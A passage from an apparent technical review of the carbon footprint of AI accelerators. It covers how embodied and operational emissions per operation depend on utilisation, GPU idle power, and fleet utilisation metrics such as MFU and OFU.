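Wu and colleagues made a similar calculation four years before Google's study. They combined the Apple workstation's manufacturing footprint of 2,000 kg, or half that for a server without GPUs, with an assumed utilisation of 30–60% and a service life of three to five years.

If utilisation means time in use, the embodied carbon of an hour's work varies more than threefold within the model's assumed ranges. A system used 30% of the time for three years works for about 7,900 hours, and each hour carries about 250 g of embodied carbon. A system used 60% of the time for five years works for about 26,300 hours, at 76 g each.

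Using location-based accounting, Wu and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the carbon was embodied and 70% operational, although they wrote in a caption that embodied carbon was half of operational carbon, or a third of the total. Either embodied share is about three times the share Google later found for its TPUs using the same accounting method. The shorter service life of Facebook's servers explains part of the difference. If they had lasted six years instead of four, at the same power, the embodied share would have been about 22%.

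The paper's text does not include the starting utilisation for the threefold fall in the translation model's footprint at 80% utilisation, but the lowest utilisation in the accompanying chart is 20%. Going from 20% to 80% quadruples the work each GPU does, so by simple proportion the footprint per unit of work should fall fourfold.

Embodied carbon per unit of work falls fourfold when a GPU does four times as much work. Operational carbon falls less, because a GPU draws more power when it works harder. If embodied carbon is 30% of the footprint at the start, a threefold fall in the total requires electricity per unit of work to fall about 2.7-fold, which would happen if the GPU drew about one and a half times as much power while doing four times as much work. The threefold fall is plausible if GPUs use a lot of electricity even when they do little, but it comes from a model and not from an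 experiment.

The threefold saving from reaching 80% utilisation also requires utilisation to start below 27%. Neither part of the footprint can fall by a larger factor than utilisation rises, unless the GPU draws less power as it does more work. Wu and colleagues assumed utilisation of 30% to 60% for Facebook's servers. Starting from 30%, reaching 80% can cut the footprint at most 2.7-fold. Starting from 60%, the limit is 1.3-fold.

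### Is embodied carbon too small to matter?

One objection to this argument is that manufacturing accounts for too little of an accelerator's emissions for its amortisation to matter. Google's data partly support this. The table shows embodied carbon as a share of emissions over six years. The last column gives the carbon intensity of electricity at which embodied and operational carbon would be equal.

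| TPU | Embodied share, location-based | Embodied share, market-based | Intensity at which the two are equal (g CO2e per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | 11% | 25% | 45 |
| v5e | 11% | 26% | 47 |
| v6e | 11% | 24% | 44 |
| v4 | 10% | 23% | 41 |
| v5p | 9% | 20% | 35 |
| Ironwood | about 8% | about 23% | – |

The shares for Ironwood come from Jouppi and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from Schneider and colleagues' lifetime totals. The shares in the table range from 20% to 26%, so the usual market-based figure of 25–30% is slightly too high.

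Some researchers expect embodied carbon to become more important as chips become harder to make. *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* (2026) states that rising fabrication emissions are causing embodied carbon to rival or even exceed operational carbon. The TPU figures don't show this trend. Embodied carbon per chip has risen steeply, but so has electricity use, and embodied carbon's share of the location-based total for Google's training chips fell from 10% for the v4 to about 8% for Ironwood. Per operation, both kinds of carbon have fallen together. *AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) reports that Ironwood's total CCI is about 3.7 times better than the v5p's, and Jouppi and colleagues report that the embodied part alone improved about 3.8 times.

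Embodied carbon is a small share of the total, which limits how much better utilisation can save by spreading it over more work. Doubling the v5p's utilisation would halve its embodied carbon per exaFLOP, from 58 g to 29 g. If electricity per operation stayed the same, total carbon per exaFLOP would fall by only 4% by the location-based method and 10% by the market-based one. In practice it would fall further, because an idle accelerator still draws power, and higher utilisation spreads that electricity over more work too. That additional saving is in operational carbon and doesn't depend on manufacturing emissions.

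The objection is much weaker where electricity is clean. Schneider and colleagues consider a scenario in which every Google data centre gets 90% of its electricity from carbon-free sources, matched locally and hour by hour. They use an intensity of 31 g per kilowatt-hour, the average for the Google regions that already exceed 90%. The v6e's electricity would then emit about 509 kg over six years, compared with 692 kg of embodied carbon, making the embodied share 58%. For a v5p on the same electricity, doubling utilisation would cut total emissions per operation by about 27%, again assuming electricity per operation stayed the same.

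Some data centres already have electricity this clean. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (Attieh, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid intensity of 33 g for a computing centre in Finland, which is below the break-even level for all five TPUs. By contrast, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 332 g for a cluster in Texas. At that intensity, a TPU's electricity would produce about seven to nine times as much carbon as its manufacture.

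Schneider and colleagues estimate that manufacturing emissions would fall by 47% if TPU manufacturers also reached 90% carbon-free electricity. This would reduce the v6e's embodied share to about 42%. They consider this scenario even more hypothetical, because electricity in the Asia-Pacific region is much further from being 90% carbon-free.

The embodied share of a chip's emissions is a poor guide to how well the chip is used. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review, states that embodied carbon can exceed operational carbon in systems that run at high utilisation on renewable energy. The renewable energy raises the embodied share, whereas high utilisation usually lowers it, because a busy chip uses more electricity over its life while its manufacturing emissions stay the same. A high embodied share can therefore result from clean electricity or from low utilisation.

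Cost gives operators a stronger reason than carbon to raise utilisation. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the cost of storing AI-generated images with that of regenerating them, and they amortise the price of a GPU with the same formula. They assume a price of $18 per TFLOP/s of peak speed, a three-year life and 40% utilisation. The hardware then costs about 48 cents per exaFLOP and the electricity about 1 cent, so doubling utilisation would nearly halve the cost of each operation.

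The comparison somewhat understates the cost of electricity, because Zheng and colleagues assume that the GPU is as efficient at 40% utilisation as at full speed. If it drew full power at 40% utilisation, the electricity would cost about 2.4 cents, still only 5% of the total. Their 40% is an estimate of how busy GPUs are, taken from a Microsoft cluster, and they multiply it by peak speed. A busy GPU rarely runs at its peak, so the true hardware cost per operation is probably higher. Even with these corrections, manufacturing accounts for a far larger share of the cost than of the carbon, and an operator that pays for its own hardware already has a good reason to keep it busy.

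### Charging for idle hours

The formula divides all of a chip's embodied carbon among the operations it performs, so idle hours raise the embodied carbon per operation. Many studies of individual jobs use a simpler rule, like the one in Software Carbon Intensity, which spreads the embodied carbon evenly over the chip's whole service life and assigns each job the share for the hours it uses.

The two rules assign different amounts of carbon to jobs. For example, jobs might occupy an accelerator with 600 kg of embodied carbon for 60% of its six-year life, or about 31,600 hours. Dividing the carbon by every hour of the accelerator's life gives 11.4 g per hour, which assigns 360 kg to the jobs and leaves 240 kg unassigned. Dividing by the occupied hours alone gives 19 g per hour, which assigns the full 600 kg to the jobs.

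Morrison and colleagues use the simpler rule in their study of Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They assign 0.013 kg of embodied carbon to each GPU-hour, based on a four-year life. A GPU used every hour for four years would be assigned about 456 kg. The project used 13.2 million GPU-hours, which comes to 172 tonnes of embodied carbon, or 4% of its total emissions of about 4,251 tonnes.

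The calculation does not account for hours when the GPUs had no job. If they had no job for a quarter of their lives, the rate needed to cover their full embodied carbon would be a third higher, and the project's share would be about 229 tonnes. Embodied carbon would still be only about 5% of the total, so the choice of rule makes little difference to this study's main results.

Allocating manufacturing carbon by the hour includes time when GPUs sit idle within a job. Part of the Olmo 3 project used reinforcement learning, in which some GPUs generate answers and others use the results to update the model. The GPUs that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for answers, and this time counts toward the total because the job had reserved the GPUs.

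Development, which includes experiments and failed runs, took 82% of the GPU-hours spent on building the models, excluding synthetic data generation. Under the same rule, at 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, development accounts for about 89 tonnes of embodied carbon and the final training runs for about 19 tonnes, so a report that covered only the final runs would omit most of the embodied carbon.

Attieh and colleagues explicitly include idle time in their study of knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. They divide a GPU's embodied carbon by the product of its lifetime and an "active utilization rate". They assume 150 kg per GPU, a five-year life, and active rates of 80% for training and 20% for inference. An hour of training is then assigned 4.3 g of embodied carbon and an hour of inference 17 g, even on the same GPU, because each hour of inference also includes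 the share from four idle hours.

This rule assigns the right total only if the assumed rates match actual use. A GPU that spent 80% of its life training models and the rest idle would have exactly its 150 kg of embodied carbon assigned to its jobs. One that spent 40% of its life on training and 40% on inference would have 375 kg assigned, two and a half times as much. In the study, varying the assumed rate changed the results much less than varying the carbon intensity of the grid, and it did not change the ranking of the methods.

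Some studies apply different rules to different parts of a fleet. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which models the footprint of AI video generation, counts the embodied carbon of every GPU provisioned for inference, whether or not it is busy, but assigns embodied carbon to training by the GPU-hour. The rules differ because the study models purchases and retirements only for inference GPUs. As a result, spare capacity raises the embodied carbon of inference but not that of training.

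Schneider and colleagues use both approaches in one paper. Their fleet-wide CCI includes idle periods, because it divides emissions by the operations the chips actually performed. For two training jobs, however, they spread each machine's manufacturing and transport emissions evenly over six years and assign each training step the emissions for the seconds it lasts. They also exclude periods when any of a job's machines was in use less than 80% of the time. On v5e machines, the two jobs had market-based CCIs of 249 g and 310 g per exaFLOP, well below the fleet figure of 398 g. On v6e machines, they had CCIs of 142 g and 184 g, on either side of the fleet figure of 156 g. Excluding idle time can make a job's CCI much lower than its fleet's, but the size of the effect depends on the job and the chip.

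The best rule for assigning embodied carbon depends on the purpose. An engineer comparing two ways to run a job can assign it by the hour of use, because the idle time between jobs is the same in both cases. A company that divides its whole footprint among its users must also account for the idle hours. If it adds them to the active jobs, a customer's footprint rises whenever other customers leave, even if that customer's own use stays the same. The company can avoid this by reporting the idle hours separately as part of its own footprint, which also shows how much embodied carbon its unused capacity represents.

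## The electricity that idle accelerators still use

An under-used accelerator draws less power than a busy one, but its electricity use falls proportionally less than its work does, because the chip draws power even when idle. Lower utilisation therefore raises both the operational and the embodied carbon per operation.

### Adding idle power to the formula

With electricity included, the carbon per operation becomes

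E ÷ (P × U × L) + c × (D × B + (1 − D) × I) ÷ (P × U).

The first term is the embodied carbon, as before. In the second, c is the carbon intensity of the electricity in grams per joule, D is the duty cycle, B is the chip's power in watts while it works, and I is its power while idle. If I were zero, the electricity per operation would be the same at any duty cycle. Because an idle chip does draw power, the electricity counted for each working hour also includes what the chip uses during the corresponding idle time, which is 40 minutes at a duty cycle of 60% and 2 hours 20 minutes at 30%.

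*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 draws about 696 W under full load. *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) found that it draws 122 W when it has a program loaded but nothing to do. Suppose the two accelerators with 600 kg of embodied carbon and duty cycles of 30% and 60% are H100s that always have a program loaded and perform 400 TFLOP/s while working, about 40% of their peak. Assume also that their electricity emits 345 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, which was Google's location-based average for 2024 according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the result in grams of CO2e per exaFLOP, excluding electricity for the host and cooling.

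| Duty cycle | Electricity while working | Electricity while idle | Embodied carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 167 | 3 | 9 |
| 60% | 167 | 19 | 13 |
| 30% | 167 | 68 | 26 |
| 10% | 167 | 263 | 79 |

Cutting utilisation from 60% to 30% doubles the embodied carbon per exaFLOP and raises the operational carbon by only 26%. In grams, however, the operational increase is nearly four times as large, at 49 g against 13 g. Over six years, a chip at 30% utilisation uses about 15,500 kWh, which is 37% less than the roughly 24,500 kWh it would use at 60%, but it does half the work.

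A chip can also be under-used because it works slowly, which again saves little electricity. Schneider and colleagues' figures for two training jobs imply that, on both the TPU v5e and the v6e, one job performed about a third fewer operations per second than the other but drew only about a fifth less power.

### Execution-idle in a research cluster

In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPUs have a program loaded but nothing to do, which was largely unknown before. They took readings every second for 31 days from 756 NVIDIA GPUs of six types in a university's AI cluster. More than half were L40 or L40S cards, and only 96 were A100s, H100s or B200s, the types that large AI developers mostly use. The GPUs ran with their default power settings.

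Lei and colleagues divided GPU time into three states. In deep idle, no program is loaded and the GPU draws its baseline power. In execution-idle, a program is loaded, but computing and memory activity stay below 5% and data traffic below 1 GB per second for at least five seconds. Any other time with a program loaded is active execution. In one job on an L40S, the card drew about 110 W during execution-idle pauses of around ten seconds. When the program ended, the card's draw fell to about 35 W.

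The main analysis covers 11,791 jobs that lasted at least two hours, since these used 91% of the energy of all jobs.

| State | Share of job time | Share of job energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep idle | 24% | 7% |
| Execution-idle | 15% | 10% |
| Active execution | 61% | 83% |

A job can be in deep idle, for example, while it downloads a model before using its GPU. When deep idle within jobs is excluded, execution-idle accounts for 19.7% of the time that programs were loaded and 10.7% of the energy. These shares depend somewhat on the five-second minimum for counting a pause. The energy share rises to 13.9% with a one-second minimum and falls to 8.0% with a ten-second minimum.

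Training jobs spent 13% of this time and 6% of their energy in execution-idle. For jobs that served live requests, the shares were 61% and 48%, because their GPUs wait between requests. Lei and colleagues sorted jobs by keywords in their records, so the categories are approximate. Idle time also varied widely between jobs. A quarter of all jobs were execution-idle for more than 20% of the time, and serving can't explain all of them, because only 14.6% of jobs were confirmed as serving.

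The cluster's GPUs used 74,491 kWh, or 41.6% of what they would have used running continuously at their rated power. This percentage is a poor measure of efficiency because the 110 W drawn by an idle L40S raises it just as power used for useful work does.

### Why GPUs pause and why their power stays high

To find out what causes the pauses, Lei and colleagues examined up to ten seconds of activity before each of 4.6 million execution-idle intervals. In 48% of cases, the GPU had been exchanging a lot of data with its host, which is typical of loading and preparing data. Another 17% followed heavy network traffic, such as reading files from shared storage or communicating with other machines, and 2% followed transfers over NVLink, a fast direct connection between GPUs. The remaining 33% came straight after a burst of computing, as happens when a training job waits for its other GPUs to catch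 up. These causes are likely but unproven, because the researchers couldn't see inside the programs.

Half of the pauses lasted nine seconds or less, and 90% lasted 44 or less. Lei and colleagues suggest that GPUs keep their clock speeds high during pauses to resume work quickly. But clock speeds also stay high during long pauses. In a controlled test, power was still elevated after 34 minutes.

Vadari traced the extra power to the software connection that a program opens when it starts using an NVIDIA GPU. Opening the connection raises an H100's clock from 345 to 1,980 MHz, where it stays even if the GPU does nothing. The amount of data in the GPU's memory has almost no effect on power use, so a large idle model uses about as much power as a small one.

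| GPU | No program loaded (W) | Program loaded, no activity (W) | Rated power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 54 | 80 | 300 |
| L40S | 36 | 103 | 350 |
| H100 | 72 | 122 | 700 |
| B200 | 182 | 234 | 1,000 |

The L40S readings agree well with those of Lei and colleagues.

### Reducing idle power

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies on GPUs answering requests to a language model. The first was a program that slowed an L40S's clocks after three seconds of inactivity. Slowing only the computing clock cut average power by 22% but raised the 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, from 2.31 to 2.99 seconds. Slowing the memory clock as well cut power by 34% and raised that response time to 6.03 seconds.

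The second remedy concentrated the requests on a few of eight GPUs and slowed the clocks of the others. This used 56% as much energy as sharing the work equally among all eight. The 95th-percentile response time rose by 80% with four GPUs carrying the load and by 93% with two. Average utilisation across the eight GPUs hardly changed, so two clusters with the same average utilisation can use very different amounts of electricity.

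In late 2025 NVIDIA added a driver setting that stops the clock from rising when a program merely connects to the GPU. Vadari found that it removed roughly 95–100% of the extra idle power on all four GPUs. The first request after a pause took about 0.15 seconds longer on an H100 and 0.2 seconds longer on an A100, and later requests were as fast as before. The university cluster ran an older driver that lacked the setting.

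Vadari tested the setting on serving, not training, where a GPU might have to speed up again after every pause. The savings should still be worthwhile, because an H100's power fell to its baseline within four seconds and half the pauses in the university cluster lasted at least nine seconds. Unloading the program is worse for pauses this short. Vadari calculates that reloading even a small language model onto an H100 takes as much energy as leaving it loaded for 1.2 minutes.

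Vadari also estimates that the setting could save about 460 GWh a year worldwide, with a range of 92 to 1,766 GWh. The central estimate assumes that every idle GPU has a program loaded, which is too pessimistic judging by the university cluster. But it covers only the 3.76 million GPUs that NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023.

### Do idle machines draw 60% of their average power?

Schneider and colleagues state that idle machines use about 60% of their average power. This seems hard to reconcile with the H100, which draws only about 10% of its full-load power when no program is loaded.

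For the 60% figure, Schneider and colleagues cite *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, a 2007 study by Fan, Weber and Barroso of Google's ordinary servers, not TPUs. Idle power in those servers was "generally never below 50% of peak", and average power ranged from about 60% of peak across a whole data centre to 78% for Gmail. Idle power was therefore roughly 64–84% of the average, so 60% is slightly low even for the servers in the study.

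Two older TPUs drew just over half as much power when idle as they did on average in production. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google report in *TPU v4* (2023) that a TPU v4 and its memory drew 90 W when idle and an average of 170 W in production, a ratio of 53%. For the TPU v3, the ratio was 56%.

Much of the remaining gap comes from comparing idle power with different baselines. A fleet's average power includes idle time, so it is lower than a busy machine's power. Google's v5e machines averaged 1,171 W across the fleet but 1,386 W and 1,728 W in the two training jobs. Idle power at 60% of the fleet average would be about 700 W, or 41–51% of the power during training.

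Idle power depends even more on whether a program is loaded. When Lei and colleagues replayed a record of real requests on an L40S, the card averaged 124 W. It drew 105 W, or 85% of that average, while waiting with a program loaded. With no program loaded, it would have drawn 35 W, or 28%. The same card's idle power can therefore be far above or far below 60% of its average.

The server's host processors also draw power when idle. Vercellino and colleagues measured 64 W for each idle host processor in servers with two of them and four H100s. That adds 32 W per GPU to the 72.5 W they measured for an idle H100.

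The effect of this idle power across a fleet depends on how long machines stand idle. Elsworth and colleagues found that idle machines accounted for 10% of the energy used for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. That figure covers spare machines kept ready for surges and failures, so it isn't directly comparable with the university cluster's similar 10.7% for execution-idle, which covers pauses within running programs.

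### Manufacturing and electricity in an idle hour

An accelerator with 600 kg of embodied carbon wastes 11.4 g of that carbon each hour it is idle, plus the carbon from the electricity it uses. An idle H100 uses 0.115 kWh per hour with no program loaded and 0.169 kWh with one, including its share of the host's processors and 10% for cooling and other overheads.

The table compares three carbon intensities: Google's location-based and market-based averages for 2024, and the 31 g per kilowatt-hour of its cleanest regions in 2023.

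| Carbon intensity (g CO2e per kWh) | Idle electricity, no program (g per hour) | Idle electricity, program loaded (g per hour) | Embodied share of the waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 40 | 58 | 16–22% |
| 94 | 11 | 16 | 42–51% |
| 31 | 4 | 5 | 68–76% |

Most of the carbon an idle accelerator wastes comes from electricity on a carbon-heavy grid and from manufacturing on a clean one. The two sources are equal when the grid emits about 67 g per kilowatt-hour if a program is loaded, or 99 g if none is. These thresholds are probably somewhat high, because the calculation leaves out the idle power of the host's memory and fans.

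The split hardly changes for a TPU v5p, although the chip has much more embodied carbon and probably a much higher idle power. If it draws 60% of its average power when idle, embodied carbon makes up 14%, 38% and 65% of an idle hour's emissions at the three intensities.

An operator can avoid the wasted electricity by changing the driver setting, closing unused programs or switching machines off. On a carbon-heavy grid, these steps avoid most of the wasted carbon. In Google's cleanest regions, even switching off an idle H100 and its host would save only about 4 to 5 g an hour, and the 11.4 g of embodied carbon would remain.

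## How utilisation is measured across a fleet

Google calculates embodied carbon per operation from a count of the operations its TPUs perform. Operators of NVIDIA GPUs usually use other measures of utilisation, which can give very different results for the same chips. The table lists the main measures, from coarsest to finest.

| Measure | What it counts | Where the reading comes from |
|---|---|---|
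| Installed and powered | Chips the operator owns and has switched on | Inventories and power meters |
| Allocation rate | Share of chips that belong to some job | The scheduler's records |
| Duty cycle | Share of time in which a chip is in use at all | The chip's driver, for example through nvidia-smi |
| Processor activity | Average share of the chip's processors that hold work | Counters on the chip |
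| Matrix-unit activity | Share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are working | Counters on the chip |
| MFU (model FLOPs utilisation) | Arithmetic the model needs per second, divided by peak speed | The training program's own calculation |
| Goodput | Share of running time that moves the job forward | Job logs and saved copies of the model |

### Installed, allocated and in use

A chip's manufacturing emissions have all occurred before it leaves its crate or gets a power connection, so an average that covers only working machines overstates a fleet's utilisation. Schneider and colleagues, for example, excluded machines that had power readings but no performance data, which happens when Google has only just installed them. Excluding these machines probably matters little in a stable fleet, but it could matter more in one that is growing quickly.

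A high allocation rate shows demand for the chips, but an allocated chip may not be computing. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined about 40 million records of jobs that Alibaba had placed on its GPU machines. They checked whether each job ever became ready, meaning that it had its GPUs, had downloaded and started its software, and could begin to compute. In 52.7% of the records, the job never became ready, even though its machine had enough GPUs.

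A job that fails within a minute counts as much in this percentage as one that holds its GPUs for a week, so Alibaba did not necessarily lose half its capacity this way. When Zhang and Liao replayed the data and weighted jobs by the number of GPUs they requested, jobs that never became ready held 43.6% of the cluster's GPUs. This figure still doesn't show how long those jobs held the GPUs. On the other hand, a job that crashed just after becoming ready counts as a success.

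Duty cycle, the share of time in which the GPU is running any program or copying data, comes closer to measuring work. On NVIDIA hardware, people usually read it from nvidia-smi, a status tool that comes with the driver and labels the figure "GPU utilisation". However, a GPU has many processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and duty cycle doesn't measure how many of them are busy.

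Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, showed that nvidia-smi can report 100% utilisation on an NVIDIA A100 when only one of its 108 processors, less than 1% of the total, is in use. They ran a program that only repeated a loop, and varied the number of processors it used.

Sheinberg and colleagues instead recommend a counter called SM Activity, which operators can read through NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). It measures the average share of processors that have work assigned, so it rises as the looping program spreads across the chip. But a loop running on all 108 processors would score 100% while computing nothing useful. A processor also counts as active while its work waits for data from memory.

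### Matrix units, MFU and goodput

Most of a modern GPU's peak speed comes from its matrix multiplication units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. In each clock cycle, the matrix units in each processor of an H100 can perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while the ordinary units can perform 256 on 32-bit numbers. If every processor spent all its time on ordinary arithmetic, SM Activity would be 100%, but the GPU would reach less than 7% of its advertised 16-bit speed. DCGM also reports the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are working. This is a much better guide to arithmetic than SM Activity, although it doesn't show the clock speed or whether the model needed the result.

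To calculate model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), engineers work out how many operations a training step needs, divide by the time the step takes, and express the result as a percentage of the hardware's peak speed. An H100 that completes 396 TFLOP of necessary arithmetic each second has an MFU of 40%, because its 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s. Engineers don't need access to the chip's counters for this, but they do need a correct formula for each type of model.

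Measuring utilisation also requires choosing the right peak, which is harder when a job uses several number formats. Suppose half the operations on a newer GB200 use a 16-bit format with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, and half use an 8-bit format with a peak of 5,000. The correct peak for the mixture is 3,333 TFLOP/s, not the simple average of 3,750, because the 16-bit half takes twice as long as the 8-bit half.

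Goodput accounts for work that a job loses. A long training job regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If a machine fails, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats every step since then. The lost steps can have the same MFU as the steps that are kept, so operators need the job's logs to work out how much of its running time produced lasting progress.

Utilisation has no single definition. Vahdat and colleagues proposed measuring emissions per unit of goodput, which excludes both unused capacity and work lost to failures. Schneider and colleagues developed compute carbon intensity (CCI) from that proposal. CCI reflects under-use, but it counts an operation even if a failure later wipes out the result. Schneider and colleagues left out the correction for failures because it requires reliability data for each workload and could obscure the differences between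 chips.

### Multiplying the layers

These measures can be multiplied together when each is a share of what remains after the previous one. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 accelerators, which provide 24,000 accelerator-hours a day.

| Layer | Rate | Accelerator-hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | – | 24,000 |
| Allocated to a job | 90% | 21,600 |
| Running while allocated | 80% | 17,280 |
| MFU while running | 40% | 6,912 (at full speed) |
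| Goodput | 93% | 6,428 (at full speed) |

The fleet does as much lasting work as 268 accelerators running perfectly, or about 27% of its peak. None of the four rates looks disastrous on its own, and a manager who saw only the allocation rate would think the fleet was nearly full.

The choice of measure greatly affects the carbon figure. A TPU v5p at full utilisation has 12.7 g of embodied carbon per exaFLOP. Treating the 90% allocation rate as its utilisation would give 14 g, but the correct figure for lasting work at 27% of peak is 47 g.

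Raising any layer by a tenth of its current value raises the total by a tenth. Increasing allocation from 90% to 99% therefore has the same effect as increasing MFU from 40% to 44%. After that, allocation has almost no room to improve, but MFU still has some.

This calculation can count the same loss twice. If engineers measure MFU over all the time a job holds its chips, including pauses and restarts, the 40% already reflects those losses. Multiplying it by 80% and 93% would then understate the fleet's utilisation.

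### Deriving OFU from two readings

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes overall FLOP utilisation (OFU), a measure NVIDIA engineers developed to estimate MFU from the chip alone.

The derivation starts with the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are working. While they work, they perform close to a fixed peak number of operations per cycle, so the share of active cycles roughly equals actual operations per cycle divided by that peak.

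Peak speed is a rate per second, calculated by multiplying the number of processors by the operations each can perform per cycle and by the maximum clock speed. For the H100 this is 132 × 4,096 × 1,830 MHz, or 989 TFLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's data sheet.

A GPU often runs below its maximum clock speed to limit its power use and temperature. It then completes the same work per cycle but fewer cycles per second. Multiplying by the ratio of the two clock speeds corrects for this:

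OFU = matrix-unit activity × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock).

Pedersen and colleagues found that an H100's clock averaged 1,352 MHz during one long matrix multiplication. If a job ran at that clock speed and kept the matrix units active in half of all cycles, its OFU would be 50% × 1,352 ÷ 1,830, or 37%. The divisor has to be the maximum clock speed of the matrix units, 1,830 MHz. Other parts of the H100 can run at up to 1,980 MHz, and using that number would give 34%.

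OFU needs no formula for the model and no changes to the training program. It doesn't depend on the number format either, because it counts active cycles instead of operations. This makes it practical to collect from every job in a fleet.

### How accurate OFU is

Pedersen and colleagues first tested OFU on matrix multiplications, where the exact number of operations is known. They ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for each of seven combinations of GPU (H100 or GB200) and number format. Each ran for five minutes, and the team compared OFU with the utilisation calculated from the measured speed.

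OFU was usually too high, mainly because of padding. A GPU divides a matrix into tiles of fixed size and pads any incomplete tile with zeros. With tiles 128 rows high, a matrix of 130 rows takes up two tiles, so the GPU processes 256 rows and does almost twice the necessary work. A matrix of 4,100 rows takes up 33 tiles, or 4,224 rows, so padding adds only 3% to the work. In the tests, padding could add more than 50% for matrices with fewer than 512 rows and columns. For those with at least 4,096, it added 2–5% on average and about 12% at most.

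To correct for padding, the engineers used a separate run to count the operations the GPU performed, then scaled OFU down accordingly. On the H100, this cut the average error from 1.6–3.5 percentage points to 0.5 or less. On the GB200, an error of about one point remained. In every combination, at least 95% of the corrected figures were within two points of the true value. But the correction requires a special profiling tool, so OFU for ordinary jobs still includes the padding.

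Clock sampling causes a much smaller error. The activity counter averages over the time since the last reading, but the clock reading is for a single instant, and the clock speed can change several times a second. These errors largely cancel out over many readings. Over 50 minutes, the estimate from readings every 30 seconds was within about 0.2 percentage points of the estimate from readings every second. Readings should be no more than 30 seconds apart, because the activity counter averages over at most 30 seconds.

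OFU also excludes arithmetic outside the matrix units. This hardly matters for language models, because most are transformers, and matrix multiplication makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer.

In a harder test, Pedersen and colleagues compared OFU with the MFU reported by 608 real training jobs, which each ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. The correlation across all the jobs was only 0.53, where 1 would mean that the two measures rise and fall in perfect proportion. The paper's headline figure of 0.78 excludes 82 jobs for which the training software had miscounted the operations.

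Leaving out the 82 jobs is reasonable, because the engineers found specific mistakes in the software's formulas. Still, OFU and MFU differed by more than 10 percentage points for 16.7% of the remaining jobs. The average difference was 12 points for jobs on 16 GPUs and less than 5 points for every job size from 768 GPUs upwards. Over the 608 jobs, OFU averaged 25.0% and MFU 25.1%, but this close match is partly luck, because the inflated MFU of some jobs offset the lower MFU of others.

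OFU did better in a training project on 6,144 GB200s. Across the project's 174 jobs, each job's average OFU had a correlation of 0.977 with its MFU. OFU is therefore reliable for large jobs and fleet averages, but a small job's OFU can be far from its MFU.

### Why reported MFU fails at fleet scale

NVIDIA developed OFU after reviewing its own GPU clusters and finding that only about 20% of workloads reported MFU. The others needed the calculation added to their code, which is a lot of work in a fleet with hundreds of users. The review's average training MFU, also about 20%, therefore covers only the workloads that reported it. These may not be typical, because teams that measure their efficiency are probably also more likely to work on it.

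Some jobs reported the wrong MFU. One job on 288 GPUs reported an MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, while the chips' counters gave an OFU of 25.58%. The job was training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sections, or experts. The model saved work by compressing its data from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the experts. The software's formula used the full 2,048, so it counted about three times the actual number of operations. The corrected MFU was 18.45%, below the average of the 608 jobs.

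The counters gave a figure closer to the true MFU than the report did, but it was still seven percentage points too high. Padding and repeated calculations could explain the difference, because OFU includes both.

A second mistake affected models that combine several types of layer. The software counted every layer as the same standard type, which gave an MFU of 24.5% when OFU was 15.6%. After engineers corrected the formula, a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had an MFU of about 18% and an OFU of about 18.6%. Errors like these are likely to recur because researchers keep changing their model designs, and the formula has to change each time.

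The two measures can also differ when neither is wrong. Training reuses intermediate results from earlier in each step, and many programs save memory by discarding some of them and recalculating them later. A model for generating images and video, trained on 256 GB200s, had an MFU of 26% and an OFU of 34%. When engineers added the repeated calculations to the MFU formula, it gave 33%. MFU is meant to include only the arithmetic the model needs, so 26% is the better figure, although Pedersen and colleagues treat it as a miscount. The OFU of 34% is a fair measure of how hard the chips worked.

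### What the sampling interval hides

An average can hide pauses shorter than the time between readings. Sheinberg and colleagues took readings from the 319 A100s in a Princeton University cluster every 100 milliseconds, the shortest interval that DCGM supports. Compared with these, readings of the same job every second and every ten seconds smoothed away sharp drops in activity.

For 12 hours, the GPUs in one 16-GPU job were idle for one second in every seven, apparently while they waited for one another. A ten-second average would include between one and two idle seconds, so it would stay at 80–90% of the job's working level and never show an idle GPU. One-seventh of the job's 192 GPU-hours is about 27 GPU-hours, somewhat more than the 21 that Sheinberg and colleagues give. Lei and colleagues would not count any of these pauses as execution-idle, because they set a minimum of five seconds.

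The sampling interval has less effect on measurements of long-run utilisation. If a counter averages over the whole time between readings, the job's average is the same whether an operator collects it every 100 milliseconds or every ten seconds. The shorter interval helps operators find pauses that another job could fill. Readings taken at a single instant are less reliable, because a reading every seven seconds could catch this job's pause every time or miss it every time.

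The MIT SuperCloud, another research cluster, also took readings from its GPUs every 100 milliseconds, but it used nvidia-smi, which doesn't show how many of a GPU's processors are busy. Earlier studies of clusters at Microsoft and other companies used similarly coarse measures and took readings only every 100 seconds.

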